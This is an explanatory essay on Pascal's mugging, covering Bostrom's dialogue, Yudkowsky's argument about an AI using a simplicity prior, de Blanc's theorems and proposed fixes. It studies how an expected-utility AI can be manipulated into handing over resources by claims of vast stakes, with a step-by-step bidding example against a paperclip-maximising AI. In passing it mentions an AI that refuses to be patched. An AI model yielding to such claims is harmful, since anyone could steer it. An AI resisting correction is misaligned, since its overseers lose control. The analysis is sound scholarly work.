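# Pascal's Mugging: How Claims of Vast Stakes Can Steer AI Agents That Maximise Expected Utility

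## The mugger's offer and the arithmetic behind it

Pascal's mugging is a problem in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose when it is unsure of the outcomes. A stranger asks for something small, such as the money in your wallet, and claims that something of vast but finite value depends on your handing it over. The claim is almost certainly false, but the stranger can make the stake as large as he likes. If an agent multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability, a large enough stake may outweigh its doubts, and it then hands over what he asked for. The stake can be a reward or a threatened harm, and whoever makes the claim counts as the mugger, even if they are sincere.

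The name comes from a 2007 blog post by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, who asked how an AI that does this multiplication would behave. Most people refuse such an offer without being able to say exactly what is wrong with it. A program that maximises expected utility and follows no other rule will refuse only if refusing has the higher expected utility.

### Expected utility

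Utility is a number that measures how good an outcome is by the agent's own standards. Credence is the probability the agent gives to a claim, from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). To find the expected utility of an act, take each outcome the act might have, multiply its utility by its probability, and add up the products. Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, an Oxford doctoral thesis on gambles of this kind, writes it as

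EU(X) = Σ p(o)u(o)

where X is the act, o runs over its possible outcomes, p(o) is the probability of an outcome given that act, and u(o) is its utility. The philosophers Hájek and Jackson, in *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations*, illustrate the rule with a coin toss that pays you $10 on heads and costs you $1 on tails. If you value every dollar equally, taking the bet has an expected utility of (0.5 × 10) + (0.5 × −1) = 4.5. Declining it has an expected utility of 0, so you should take it.

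The rule that one should pick the act with the highest expected utility is "the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality", in the words of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022). Much of its standing rests on a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944. They started from an agent's preferences among gambles and laid down four conditions, or axioms:

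- Completeness: of any two gambles, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: if the agent prefers A to B, it still does so after someone mixes the same chance of some third thing into both.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

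An agent whose preferences satisfy all four axioms chooses as if it were maximising the expected value of a utility function. Anyone who wants to reject expected utility therefore has to say which axiom they reject.

One reason to obey the axioms is that an agent who violates them can be exploited. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, imagines a professor in 1955 with three possible contracts. The professor values prestige, and so prefers a full professorship at $5,000 to an associate one at $5,500, and the associate post to an assistant one at $6,000. But the professor prefers the assistant post to the full one, because the pay gap between them is large enough to outweigh the prestige. The dean charges $20 for each swap to a preferred contract. After three swaps, the professor has the original contract again and is $60 poorer. This is a money pump, a sequence of choices, each acceptable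 to the agent, that leaves it with a sure loss it could have avoided. Gustafsson finds compelling money pumps against agents who violate any of the first three axioms, but only something close to a money pump against agents who violate Continuity.

An older argument for maximising expected utility appeals to the long run. If you repeat a gamble often enough, your average gain per round will almost certainly be close to the gamble's expected utility. Kosonen objects that this holds only for some runs of gambles. If the chance of ever winning stays negligible over all the rounds that anyone will play, refusing almost certainly does better, and the long-run argument then counts against maximising expected utility.

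### Bostrom's dialogue

The best-known version of the mugging is *Pascal's mugging*, a three-page dialogue by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009). The victim is Blaise Pascal, the seventeenth-century mathematician. The mugger has forgotten his gun, so he offers to come back tomorrow with double the wallet's value, or ten times its value, if Pascal hands it over now.

Pascal puts the chance that the mugger will keep his word at 1 in 1,000. The mugger raises his offer to 2,000 times the contents of the wallet, which holds 10 livres. At 1 in 1,000, a promise of 20,000 livres has an expected return of 20 livres for Pascal's 10. Pascal still refuses, with good reason. His estimate was for a promise of 100 livres. He thinks the mugger is much less likely to deliver 20,000, and doubts that he has that much money. If the chance is below 1 in 2,000, Pascal would lose money on average by accepting.

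So the mugger offers utility instead of money. He first gets Pascal to agree that he maximises expected utility, that his utility is unbounded (for any outcome, another could be better by any amount), and that two happy days are worth exactly twice as much to him as one. The mugger then says he is an "Operator of the Seventh Dimension" whose magical powers let him grant any finite amount of utility. Pascal's credence that the mugger has these powers is one in a quadrillion (10^15). When the mugger asks how likely it is that he has the powers *and* will use them to keep any promise he makes tonight, however generous, Pascal says one in 10 quadrillion.

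Pascal loses his wallet because of that answer. It applies to promises of every size, so he can no longer argue, as he did when the mugger was offering livres, that a bigger promise is harder to believe. The mugger also hears the probability before he names the reward, so he only has to name one large enough to outweigh it.

The 10 livres are worth one happy day to Pascal, which the mugger calls 1 Util. A promise of 10 quadrillion happy days would be a fair deal, with an expected gain of 1 Util for the 1 given up. The mugger offers a hundred times that, 1,000 quadrillion days:

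| | Mugger delivers (1 in 10^16) | Mugger does not deliver | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand over the wallet | 10^18 − 1 | −1 | 99 |
| Keep the wallet | 0 | 0 | 0 |

This is the surplus of "nearly 100 Utils" that the mugger advertises. Pascal can find no flaw in the mathematics, and pays.

Pascal's credence in the offer is far lower than most people's credence in anything they bother to put a number on, so he is not being gullible. He has not broken any of the four axioms either, because they allow a utility scale without a ceiling for gambles with finitely many outcomes, such as this one. Nor is he caught in a money pump, which would guarantee a loss, because he keeps a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance of coming out far ahead. That chance would remain tiny even if he accepted such an offer every day for eighty years. He would have given up the equivalent of eighty years of happy days,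 and the probability that he had collected even once would be about 1 in 340 billion.

### Finite and infinite stakes

The dialogue borrows its victim from a much older argument, Pascal's wager, which concerns belief in God. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal’s Wager* reconstructs it, a person who wagers for God gains infinite utility if God exists and some finite amount, f, if not. With a credence of p that God exists, the expected utility of wagering is

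(∞ × p) + (f × (1 − p)) = ∞

for any p above zero. Wagering against God has only a finite expectation, so rationality seems to require everyone to wager for God except those who are completely certain that there is none.

Some critics of the infinity in that sum doubt that infinite utility makes sense at all. Hájek and Jackson show that it also breaks the Continuity axiom, which requires some gamble between salvation and nothing to be worth exactly one dollar. If salvation is infinitely good, any chance of it above zero is worth more than a dollar, and a zero chance is worth less. The most damaging objection is that mixed strategies have the same expected utility as wagering for God outright. If you toss a coin and wager for God only if it lands heads, your expected utility is half of infinity, which is still infinity. Going out for a hamburger also has infinite expected utility, provided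 there is some chance that you will end up wagering for God anyway. If every act ties for first place, the argument gives no reason to choose one over another.

Just before the end, Bostrom's Pascal confesses to doubts about infinite values. The mugger assures him that "my powers are strictly finite", so these doubts don't help him. The number 10^18 obeys ordinary arithmetic, so tossing a coin to decide whether to pay would have an expected utility of 49.5, half that of paying outright. Hájek and Jackson make the same point about the wager itself. Its audience is finite, so some finite reward is large enough to persuade even the most doubtful member who gives God any chance at all, without violating Continuity. Objections that don't depend on infinity still apply, such as that some other god or mugger might reward the opposite choice, or that a credence of exactly zero might be defensible.

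A mugger trying to exploit an expected-utility maximiser does better to promise a very large finite reward than an infinite one. An infinite promise would save him from having to find out Pascal's credence and fit the promise to it, because any credence above zero gives handing over the wallet infinite expected utility. But if Pascal sees any chance of gaining an infinite reward some other way after refusing, then refusing also has infinite expected utility, and the formula no longer favours handing over the wallet.

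Infinity can also get into the calculation without any infinite prize. In the St. Petersburg game, which Nicolaus Bernoulli posed in an early form in 1713, a fair coin is tossed until it lands heads, and the player wins $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and in general $2^n on toss n. The chances are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, so the expected payoff is

(1/2 × 2) + (1/4 × 4) + (1/8 × 8) + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …

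which grows without limit. By that measure a player should give any finite sum for one game. Yet the player has a 3/4 chance of winning $4 or less, and someone who paid $1,000 would lose money unless the first nine tosses all came up tails, a chance of 1 in 512. Hájek and Jackson think that most people would not pay more than $20.

The classic explanation is that money matters less the more of it a person has. Gabriel Cramer suggested in 1728 that the value of money might grow only as the square root of the amount. On that assumption, his version of the game, with prizes half as large, is worth only about 2.9 coins. But this solves the puzzle only when the prizes are money. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* explains that if the prizes are restated in units of utility, the expected value is infinite again. Bostrom's mugger does the same when he switches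 from offering livres to offering happy days, after checking that Pascal values each extra day as much as the last.

A more practical reply is that nobody could pay the larger prizes. If the bank can pay no more than 2^40 dollars, about $1.1 trillion, the expected payoff drops from infinity to $41. But this reply works only for a player who is certain that there is a limit, because any credence in the claim that the bank can pay every prize in full makes the expectation infinite again. Bostrom's mugging needs only one enormous prize, rather than an endless series of them, and the victim himself supplies the probability of receiving it.

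### Fanaticism, and ordinary caution

Philosophers call the general view behind Pascal's choice fanaticism. *In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2020) defines it as the view that, for any probability ε above zero and any finite value v, there is a finite value V so large that a chance ε of V, and otherwise nothing, is better than v for certain. Suppose v is 1,000 lives saved and ε is 1 in 10,000. If every life counts equally and we compare the expected number of lives saved, the gamble is better once V exceeds 10 million lives. Wilkinson notes that expected utility theory does not lead to fanaticism on its own, because an agent's utility may level off as the amount of good increases. It does lead to fanaticism if utility has no upper limit, as in Pascal's case. Despite its name, the view has serious arguments in its favour.

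Someone who rejects fanaticism can still take small risks seriously. Airliners have more than one engine, and their pilots practise for engine failures that most will never face in service, even though such failures bring down fewer than one flight in a million. It is worth paying 40 cents to remove a one-in-a-million chance of losing a $400,000 house, and somewhat more if the loss would ruin the owner. If anything, people do too little to guard against small risks. Wilkinson cites an experiment in which the subjects would pay nothing to insure against a 1 percent chance of catastrophic loss.

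Pascal puts the chance that the mugger will pay at one in 10 quadrillion, which is ten billion times smaller than one in a million. With tens of millions of airline flights a year, a fault with a one-in-a-million chance of occurring on each flight would occur dozens of times a year, so the long-run argument for taking precautions holds. But if all eight billion people alive accepted the mugger's offer every day for a century, the chance that even one of them would ever be paid would be about 3 percent.

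A tiny probability may not be all that sets the mugger's offer apart. Hájek and Jackson describe a warlord who holds a medicine that could save millions of people. If you give him your wallet, he will release it if it snows in Los Angeles next week. The chance is minute, yet paying him seems more reasonable than paying the mugger, and Hájek and Jackson doubt that any cut-off on probability would sort the two cases correctly. Weather records give some basis for estimating the chance of snow, whereas for the Seventh Dimension Pascal has only the mugger's word and a number he came up with when asked.

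## The 2007 argument about an AI that weighs hypotheses by simplicity

Bostrom's Pascal makes up his credence on the spot. An AI that maximises expected utility needs a rule for turning evidence into probabilities, even for claims as odd as the mugger's. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Pascal's Mugging: Tiny Probabilities of Vast Utilities*, asked what would happen if the AI used the best-known formal rule, which gives simpler hypotheses higher probabilities. He feared that one sentence from a stranger could then outweigh everything else in the AI's calculations.

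He published the post on 19 October 2007 on Overcoming Bias, a group blog about errors in reasoning. He had discussed a variant of the problem with Nick Hay, Peter de Blanc and Marcello Herreshoff in the summer of 2006, but still had no answer that satisfied him, so he put the question to the blog's readers. Bostrom credited the post two years later in a footnote to his dialogue.

### Simplicity as a number

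Occam's razor is the advice to prefer the simpler of two explanations that fit the data equally well. A program can follow that advice only if it has some way to measure simplicity. The standard measure is Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a given output. Hutter (2007), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, writes it as

K(x) = min { l(p) : U(p) = x }

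where U is a fixed general-purpose computer, p is a program that outputs x, and l(p) is the length of p in bits. A string of 32 repetitions of "01" has a short program. A string of 64 coin tosses probably has none much shorter than the string itself. Switching to a different computer changes K by no more than a constant, which is the same for every x.

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff found a way to turn program lengths into probabilities. If you write a program by tossing a fair coin for each bit, the chance of producing a particular K-bit program is 2^-K, so any given short program is far more likely than any given long one. Solomonoff's probability for a series of observations is the total chance of all the programs whose output begins with that series. The shortest programs contribute most of this total, so it is roughly 2^-K, where K is the length of the shortest one. Each extra bit in that length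 halves the probability, and twenty extra bits divide it by about a million.

Solomonoff induction uses these numbers as priors, the probabilities an agent assigns before it sees any evidence, and updates them by Bayes's rule as observations come in. Each hypothesis is a program that would generate what the agent observes, perhaps by simulating a whole universe that contains the agent. Besides Occam's razor, the method follows a principle that Hutter traces to Epicurus, which is to keep every explanation that fits the data, so the agent may consider a hypothesis extremely improbable but never discards it for being absurd.

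Yudkowsky had good reason to take this rule seriously. Hutter reports that its predictions converge rapidly on the truth for any sequence a computer could generate, and that combining it with decision theory gives an optimal learning agent for an unknown environment. But no program can compute K for every string, so nobody can build an AI that follows the rule exactly. Yudkowsky imagined one that ran "some bounded analogue" of it.

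### Large stakes with short descriptions

Solomonoff's prior penalises a hypothesis for the length of its program. It takes no account of how long the program runs or how much memory it fills, so a short program can describe an enormous world. To show how enormous, Yudkowsky used Knuth's up-arrow notation. One arrow means ordinary exponentiation, and each further arrow means repeating the operation before it:

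- 3↑3 = 3^3 = 27
- 3↑↑3 = 3^(3^3) = 3^27 = 7,625,597,484,987
- 3↑↑4 = 3^(3↑↑3), which has about 3.6 trillion digits
- 3↑↑↑3 = 3↑↑(3↑↑3), a tower of exponents with about 7.6 trillion 3s in it
- 3↑↑↑↑3 = 3↑↑↑(3↑↑↑3)

A few lines of code can define any of these numbers, but writing out either of the last two in full would take far more atoms than the known universe contains.

Yudkowsky's mugger threatens to use his "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to run a program that simulates and kills 3↑↑↑↑3 people unless he is given five dollars. Yudkowsky concedes that this hypothesis is much more complicated than it sounds. Our world would have to be a simulation inside another world that can run computations of any finite size, and the mugger would have to be in contact with someone there. A program describing all of this has to specify each part, so the hypothesis has an exponentially smaller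 prior probability than the short English phrase suggests.

Suppose the whole story takes 10,000 bits. Its prior is then 2^-10,000, or about 10^-3,010. Suppose too that the mugger threatens only 3↑↑4 people, which is nothing next to 3↑↑↑↑3. The expected number of deaths on this hypothesis is about

10^-3,010 × 10^3,638,334,640,024 = 10^3,638,334,637,014

Multiplying by the story's probability has removed about three thousand digits from a number with 3.6 trillion. Yudkowsky's own example is a fraction written as a decimal point, a string of zeros as long as the Bible, and then a 1. Multiplying 3↑↑↑↑3 by that fraction still gives, for all practical purposes, 3↑↑↑↑3.

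You can also ask how complicated a story would have to be for its prior to be so low that the expected loss or gain is just one unit.

| Stake | Bits of complexity that would cancel it |
|---|---|
| 3↑↑3, about 7.6 trillion | 43 |
| 10^18, the offer in Bostrom's dialogue | 60 |
| 3↑↑4 | about 12 trillion |
| 3↑↑5 | about 1.6 times 3↑↑4 |

Sixty bits of complexity, less than eight characters of plain text, would cancel the stake in the offer that Bostrom's Pascal accepted. Any serious account of the Seventh Dimension would need more than that, so an agent with Solomonoff's prior would probably turn the offer down. The prior would not protect the agent against a threat to 3↑↑4 people unless the shortest program for the mugger's story filled about 1.5 terabytes. Even then, the mugger could change the 4 to a 5. That would add only a bit or two to his story, but the number of bits needed to cancel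 the stake would have 3.6 trillion digits.

### Why he asked about a machine

Yudkowsky thought Pascal's original wager was easy to answer. For every god who rewards belief, you can imagine another who punishes it, such as a "Professor God" who admits only atheists to Heaven. Because all the rewards are infinite, and infinity is "reassuringly featureless and blank", it is easy to argue that they cancel out.

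Because the stakes are finite, the AI has to compare the chance that paying saves the 3↑↑↑↑3 people with the chance that paying dooms them. If it calculates these probabilities, it will find some difference between them. However small that difference is, multiplying it by 3↑↑↑↑3 gives a number far larger than the value of everything else the AI might care about, including the Earth.

A person would laugh at the threat and assume that the mugger was a philosopher after some quick money. Yudkowsky worried that the AI would have no equivalent reaction. A chip runs its program as written, without correcting whatever seems unreasonable. Human servants can interpret their orders sensibly, but "An AI is its code". If the code multiplies probabilities by utilities and acts on the result, the AI will act even on an absurd result unless its designers have worked out what makes it absurd and written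 that into the code as well.

Yudkowsky could not tell them what to write. He was sure that he would not pay, and he inferred that his mind did not work by Solomonoff induction. He suggested that he judged its answer to be wrong because of an instinct against being exploited by arguments that "anyone could make", a dislike of plans that lose in the most probable case, and a habit of dropping very small probabilities altogether. He also asked whether he might be the one making the mistake. He wrote that he might have an answer if he could formalise whatever made him unwilling to pay.

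Yudkowsky considered fixing the problem by penalising hypotheses for running time and memory as well as length. Formal versions of this penalty already existed. Leonid Levin's measure of complexity, as Hutter describes it, adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length, and Jürgen Schmidhuber's Speed Prior turns that measure into probabilities. Simulating N people one after another takes at least N steps, so the extra penalty divides the prior by at least N, and the number of victims cancels out. Yudkowsky agreed that this would solve the problem but called it a hack, and doubted that worlds are less likely when they need more computation. An agent who believed they were should also suspect that the galaxies are small lights on a painted backdrop, since a backdrop needs far less computation.

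When a reader objected that every AI must contain some hack, he replied that patching problems as they come to mind is bound to fail once an AI is more powerful than its makers and refuses to be patched. He wanted a rule that made sense throughout and treated the mugging as evidence that the standard rule did not.

### What the blog's readers objected

Several readers thought that the two possibilities cancel out. One, Andrew, pointed out that the mugger might kill the people even if you pay him, or spare them even if you don't. Another, Tom McCabe, asked why refusing should make the deaths more likely. For all he knew, typing "QWERTYUIOP" would cause vast suffering in some world that contains ours. He typed it without worrying because he had no reason to think it would do harm rather than good.

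Nick Tarleton accepted this about the typing but not about the mugger. He argued that someone who threatens to kill people unless you pay has given you some evidence, however weak, that he will do it. Michael Vassar disagreed, because he thought the reversed hypothesis, that paying causes the deaths, was just as simple and just as well supported. Another reader replied with the example of a mugger who has robbed you before over small things and has always kept his word. In that case at least, the evidence favours taking him literally.

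Yudkowsky thought that even the two hypotheses about typing "QWERTYUIOP" would not balance exactly. They are different scenarios with different programs, and an AI computing their priors has no reason to make them equal. He noted that if the priors differed by only 2^(-googolplex), where a googolplex is 10^(10^100), multiplying that difference by 3↑↑↑↑3 would still give about 3↑↑↑↑3. Andrew asked why the difference had to favour paying. Yudkowsky replied that it didn't: "Let the differential be negative. Same problem." The AI would then keep its five dollars, but only because it had concluded that handing them over would be a catastrophe. This seems to me the decisive reply to the cancellation argument, since two hypotheses whose programs differ in length by one bit already differ in prior by a factor of two.

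Andrew's second objection was that anyone who can imagine a stake of 3↑↑↑↑3 can also imagine a probability of 1 in 3↑↑↑↑3 and assign it to the claim. Yudkowsky answered that the agent has to calculate its probabilities rather than choose them, and description length gives nothing nearly so small. He added that events do not become less likely because they would be terrible. Physicists had to calculate whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere, and could not dismiss the possibility just because it would kill too many people. Robin Hanson did propose a reason for giving such claims tiny probabilities, which is that what a random person claims to control has little correlation with the fate of so many people. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging*, an essay on gwern.net, develops this into a prior that shrinks in proportion to the claimed payoff.

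Other readers left the probabilities alone and questioned the value of the stake. Vassar suggested counting any number of identical lives as one life, which would limit the total because there cannot be 3↑↑↑↑3 distinct humans. Tarleton replied that the mugger could threaten to create 3↑↑↑↑3 units of disutility by the victim's own standards, without mentioning people. (Bostrom's mugger makes the same move when he offers Utils.)

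Wei Dai proposed weighting each person by how simple it is to specify their universe and then to locate them in it. However many people a simulated world contained, their combined weight would then be no greater than the prior of the program that runs it. Yudkowsky asked whether his life would become more valuable if he put a huge arrow in orbit pointing at him, since the arrow would make him easier to locate. Dai admitted that this was a serious problem, though he noted that the arrow would raise the value of everyone nearby by almost as much.

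One reader considered paying as a general policy rather than a single act. An agent known to give in to such threats invites more of them, and an agent busy with false threats may be unable to respond to a real one. That loss would be on the same scale as the 3↑↑↑↑3 deaths threatened. This is a good point, but it doesn't settle what a calculating agent should do, because the agent still has to compare two enormous quantities, each multiplied by a probability that it can barely estimate.

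### De Blanc's theorems

In December 2007, Peter de Blanc, a mathematician at Temple University who had taken part in the 2006 conversations, proved that the sum that defines expected utility is undefined for a broad class of agents (de Blanc, 2007, *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*). This problem arises even without a mugger.

He treats the environment as an unknown function that takes a whole number as input and returns another as output. The agent has tried finitely many inputs and knows what came back. It is now considering a new input, k, and its utility depends on the output. De Blanc makes three assumptions:

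- The agent gives a positive probability to every computable function that fits what it has seen so far.
- These probabilities do not fall too fast. Some computable function gives a positive lower limit for the probability of each of these hypotheses, based on its program.
- Utility is unbounded, and its absolute size is never less than that of some computable function that is itself unbounded.

Solomonoff's prior satisfies the second assumption, because a hypothesis with a program of K bits gets a probability of at least about 2^-K. The expected utility of trying k is

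EU(k) = Σ p(f)U(f(k))

where f runs over all the hypotheses. De Blanc's theorem is that this sum does not converge for any untried k: as you add more terms, the total never settles on a finite value.

The proof uses a function B that grows so fast that no computable function is greater than it everywhere. If all possible programs are listed in order, B(n) is the largest output that any of the first n produces on input k, ignoring programs that never halt. B is a relative of the "busy beaver" numbers, which Tibor Radó introduced in 1962. Suppose some computable function F did satisfy F(n) > B(n) for every n. By a standard theorem about computation, there would be a program that computes its own position in the list, p, and outputs F(p). That program is among the first p, so B(p) is at least F(p), which contradicts the assumption that F(p) is greater than B(p).

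De Blanc then turns each program in the list into a hypothesis about the environment. The hypothesis agrees with everything the agent has observed and, on any new input, returns the first outcome whose utility is at least as large, in absolute size, as the program's output on k. Because this procedure is mechanical, the probabilities of the resulting hypotheses can fall no faster than some computable rate, while their utilities rise as fast as B. For infinitely many hypotheses, the product of probability and utility is therefore at least 1 in absolute size, so the sum of these products cannot converge.

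A harsher penalty for complexity would not help. The theorem would still apply if the agent gave the nth program a probability proportional to 1/(n↑↑↑↑n), because up-arrow numbers are computable. More evidence would not help either, since de Blanc's hypotheses are constructed to fit all the data, and such hypotheses will still exist after any finite number of observations.

De Blanc's sequel, *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (2009), describes an agent that acts repeatedly, which is closer to an AI at work. At each step the agent takes an action and receives a perception, and its utility depends on the whole infinite sequence of perceptions. The agent's policy specifies an action after every possible history. De Blanc again assumes that every computable environment has a positive probability with a computable lower limit. If computable lower limits on utility show that it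 can rise without end, the expected utility of every policy is either undefined or plus infinity. If utility can fall without end in the same way, the expected utility of every policy is either undefined or minus infinity. If both conditions hold, it is undefined.

### An agent with no ranking of its acts

De Blanc's agent fails differently from Bostrom's Pascal. Pascal adds up finitely many outcomes and gets 99 for paying and 0 for refusing, so he has a reason to pay. De Blanc's agent gets no number for either act, so it has no reason to pay, refuse or do anything else.

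The agent can't rely on a partial total, because its decision could depend on where it stopped adding. Suppose the terms in the expected gain from paying were 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + 5 and so on. The running totals would be 1, −1, 2, −2, 3, so the agent would pay if it stopped after an odd number of terms and refuse if it stopped after an even number. If every policy has an expected utility of plus infinity, the agent is no better off, because all its options tie, as they do in Pascal's wager. Comparing two acts hypothesis by hypothesis also fails, because one can adapt de Blanc's construction so that only one of the acts has the vast outcome.

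Participants in *Alternate Approaches to Pascal's Mugging*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, discussed whether this is the same problem as the mugging. One thought that the divergence was important but did not feel like the same problem. Another replied that an agent that takes tiny chances of huge payoffs seriously will run into the divergence at once. When the mugger offers 3↑↑↑3 units of utility for your last five dollars, you have to consider the chance that you could talk him into offering more, and the chance that another mugger around the corner will offer 4↑↑↑4 when you have nothing left to give him.

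A participant called Kindly doubted that the mugger mattered much. The mugger's speech is familiar and easy to make, so it should hardly change anyone's probabilities. A shift of one part in a googolplex would decide the matter only if all the other considerations were already balanced to within one part in a googolplex, and Kindly saw no reason to expect that. Another participant gave the example of a god who tortures people for eternity if they steal from the cookie jar. The existence of monotheistic religions is some evidence for such a god, though very weak, so perhaps an AI should destroy all cookie jars. That hypothesis probably wouldn't dominate the AI's decision, but some other one would. A reader named Mitchell had made a similar point under Yudkowsky's post, saying that you can mug yourself just by thinking of the possibility.

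Kindly's argument is convincing for an ideal agent that considers every hypothesis. The mugger has no special influence over such an agent, because his story is one of infinitely many and most of the others involve larger numbers. He has a better chance against a machine that could be built, which can add up only the hypotheses it has time to examine. A finite sum always has a value, so this machine can rank its acts. But the ranking may depend on which extreme hypothesis it happened to examine, and the mugger can get it to examine his by telling it his story.

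Another of Yudkowsky's readers doubted that a vulnerable AI could do any damage. The reader argued that it would have to work through every hypothesis as complex as the mugger's before acting, and would have made no visible progress by the time the last proton decayed. This holds for an AI that insists on completing the search, but not for one that stops early and acts on what it has.

### Ways around the theorems

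De Blanc concluded in 2009 that an agent cannot use expected utility to choose a policy if it has a Solomonoff-like prior and an unbounded, computable utility function over its perceptions. He then asked which of these conditions to give up, and suggested that bounding the utility function may be the simplest choice because it guarantees that the expected utility sums converge.

Another option is to consider fewer hypotheses by giving some computable environments a probability of zero. But someone has to decide which ones to leave out, and an agent that gives a hypothesis zero probability can never come to believe it by Bayes's rule, whatever it sees. A less drastic change is to keep all the hypotheses and make each one's probability depend on how much is at stake if it is true. Such a prior can escape the theorems because it may have no computable lower limit. Calculating such a limit would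 require knowing in advance how large the output of an arbitrary program could be, which the busy beaver argument rules out.

An uncomputable utility function can also have a finite expectation for every policy, even if it has no upper limit. In de Blanc's example, an agent's utility for a sequence of perceptions is the sequence's Kolmogorov complexity. The expectation is finite because a program and a policy cannot generate a sequence much more complex than the two of them together. Each extra bit in the program therefore adds at most about one unit of utility but halves the program's probability.

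Readers of Yudkowsky's post had already made a similar suggestion, that the utility of a situation should grow no faster than the length of its shortest description. This is hard to accept as an account of what matters, because 3↑↑↑↑3 has a much shorter description than a typical number with a thousand digits. An agent whose utility tracked description length could give less weight to 3↑↑↑↑3 deaths than to a far smaller number that takes longer to describe.

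De Blanc thought his most questionable assumption was that utility depends only on what the agent perceives. He compared it to supposing that people care about their perception of their family and friends rather than about the family and friends themselves. Yudkowsky's mugger threatens people in another world whom the agent will never observe, so the theorems do not strictly cover his threat. De Blanc said that for other utility functions, whether the expected utility exists will depend on the function, and that his proof might extend to a larger class of them.

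## What the mugger controls

An agent can reach odd conclusions without anyone being able to exploit it. If it devoted its life to placating an improbable god who cares about cookie jars, it would waste its time, but nobody would profit. Bostrom's Pascal is worse off, because a stranger decides what he does next. The stranger can do this only if several conditions hold together:

- The agent's utility has no ceiling low enough to get in the mugger's way.
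- The agent's credence in the claim falls more slowly than the claimed stake rises.
- The agent believes that paying makes the good outcome more likely than refusing does.
- The mugger knows the rule by which the agent decides, or can guess it.
- The claim costs the mugger nothing to make or repeat.

### Naming the stake

Suppose the agent tells the mugger that it would lose c units of utility by paying him, and that its credence that he will do as he says is p. If the mugger promises a reward of V, paying has an expected utility of pV − c and refusing has an expected utility of 0. The agent pays whenever V is greater than c/p, so the mugger only has to calculate c/p and promise a larger reward.

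The same arithmetic works for threats. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) imagines an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. A mugger claims to control the universe and threatens to eradicate paperclips on a cosmic scale unless the AI gives him a tiny amount of resources. Suppose those resources would have made 1,000 paperclips, and the AI's credence in the threat is 10^-12. One round of bidding then goes like this:

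1. The AI states p = 10^-12 and c = 1,000.
2. The mugger works out that c/p = 10^15.
3. He threatens to destroy 5 × 10^15 paperclips.
4. The AI expects to lose 5,000 paperclips if it refuses and 1,000 if it pays, so it pays.

If the AI had put its credence at 10^-20, the mugger would have threatened 5 × 10^23 paperclips. He can also keep the stake fixed and raise his demand. At a credence of 10^-12, a threat to 10^30 paperclips lets him demand up to 10^18 paperclips, which may be everything the AI has. In *Waging War on Pascal's Mugger*, Kaczmarek describes the mugger's weapon as the freedom to enlarge the reward until the lie is "big enough".

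Keeping p secret gives little protection. If Bostrom's Pascal had declined to state his credence, the mugger could have promised 10^100 happy days, which would outweigh the loss of one happy day at any credence above 10^-100. The mugger needs to know what kind of rule Pascal follows, but he can guess the numbers.

A ceiling on utility prevents the mugger from winning by raising his offer only if it is lower than c/p. If no outcome could be more than 10^12 happy days better than the present one, Pascal's credence of 10^-16 would make the best possible promise worth a ten-thousandth of a happy day, and he would keep his wallet. With a ceiling of 10^18 happy days, he would hand it over, as he does in the dialogue.

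### How fast credence must fall

The procedure assumes that p stays the same as V grows. Baumann (2009) rejects this assumption in *Counting On Numbers*, a reply to Bostrom's dialogue, and finds it "extremely implausible" that the chance of delivery is independent of what the mugger promises. On this view, Pascal should think a promise of 1,000 happy days less likely to be kept than a promise of 10, so he should hear the promise before he names a probability.

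*Pascal's Mugging and the Order of Quantification*, a LessWrong post, explains the trick by the order in which the credence and the stake are set. The mugger can always name a stake large enough to outweigh a fixed credence, but if the credence depends on the stake, it may be small enough to cancel any stake he names. In *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, Hiller and Hasan (2023) continue Bostrom's dialogue with a Pascal who has noticed this. He compares the mugging to a game of naming the higher number, which the second player always wins.

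Going second helps Pascal only if his credence falls at least as fast as the stake rises. *Notes on Pascal’s Mugging* distinguishes three rates of decline. The table below gives the expected value of the mugger's promise at each rate, for an agent whose credence in a promise of one unit is one in a million.

| Stake V | Credence falls as 1/√V | Credence falls as 1/V | Credence falls as 1/V² |
|---|---|---|---|
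| 10^6 | 0.001 | 0.000001 | 10^-12 |
| 10^12 | 1 | 0.000001 | 10^-18 |
| 10^18 | 1,000 | 0.000001 | 10^-24 |

With the square-root rule, the agent's credence falls with every bid. In the last row it is 10^-15, but the agent will still pay up to 1,000 units.

If credence falls in proportion to the stake, every promise is worth the same amount, so the mugger gains nothing by raising his offer, though he may still gain by lowering his price. The *Notes* essay describes a mugger who asks for a penny 2,000 times instead of $20 once. It says that an agent whose credence falls faster than the stake might accept every small request while refusing the large one. The essay holds that a proportional fall prevents this, but that is true only if each promise is worth less than a penny to the agent. If each is worth two cents, the agent will refuse to pay $20 once but will pay a penny 2,000 times.

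*The Order of Quantification* closes this gap by requiring every promise to be worth less than the smallest amount Pascal could hand over. A looser limit still exposes the agent to large losses. In the discussion under *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem*, another LessWrong post, one participant considered an agent for which no promise could be worth more than twenty happy years in expectation. Muggers could take from this agent until it could barely avoid starving.

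It is harder to say why credence should fall this fast once the mugger offers magic instead of money. *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* objects to Baumann that the same magic would deliver any amount, so what matters is whether the mugger has it. Pascal's credence that the mugger will keep a promise is his credence in the magic multiplied by the chance that a mugger with magic would keep that promise. If that chance never drops below one in ten, as Pascal's answers in the dialogue imply, his credence in the promise never drops below a tenth of his credence in the magic, however large the promise.

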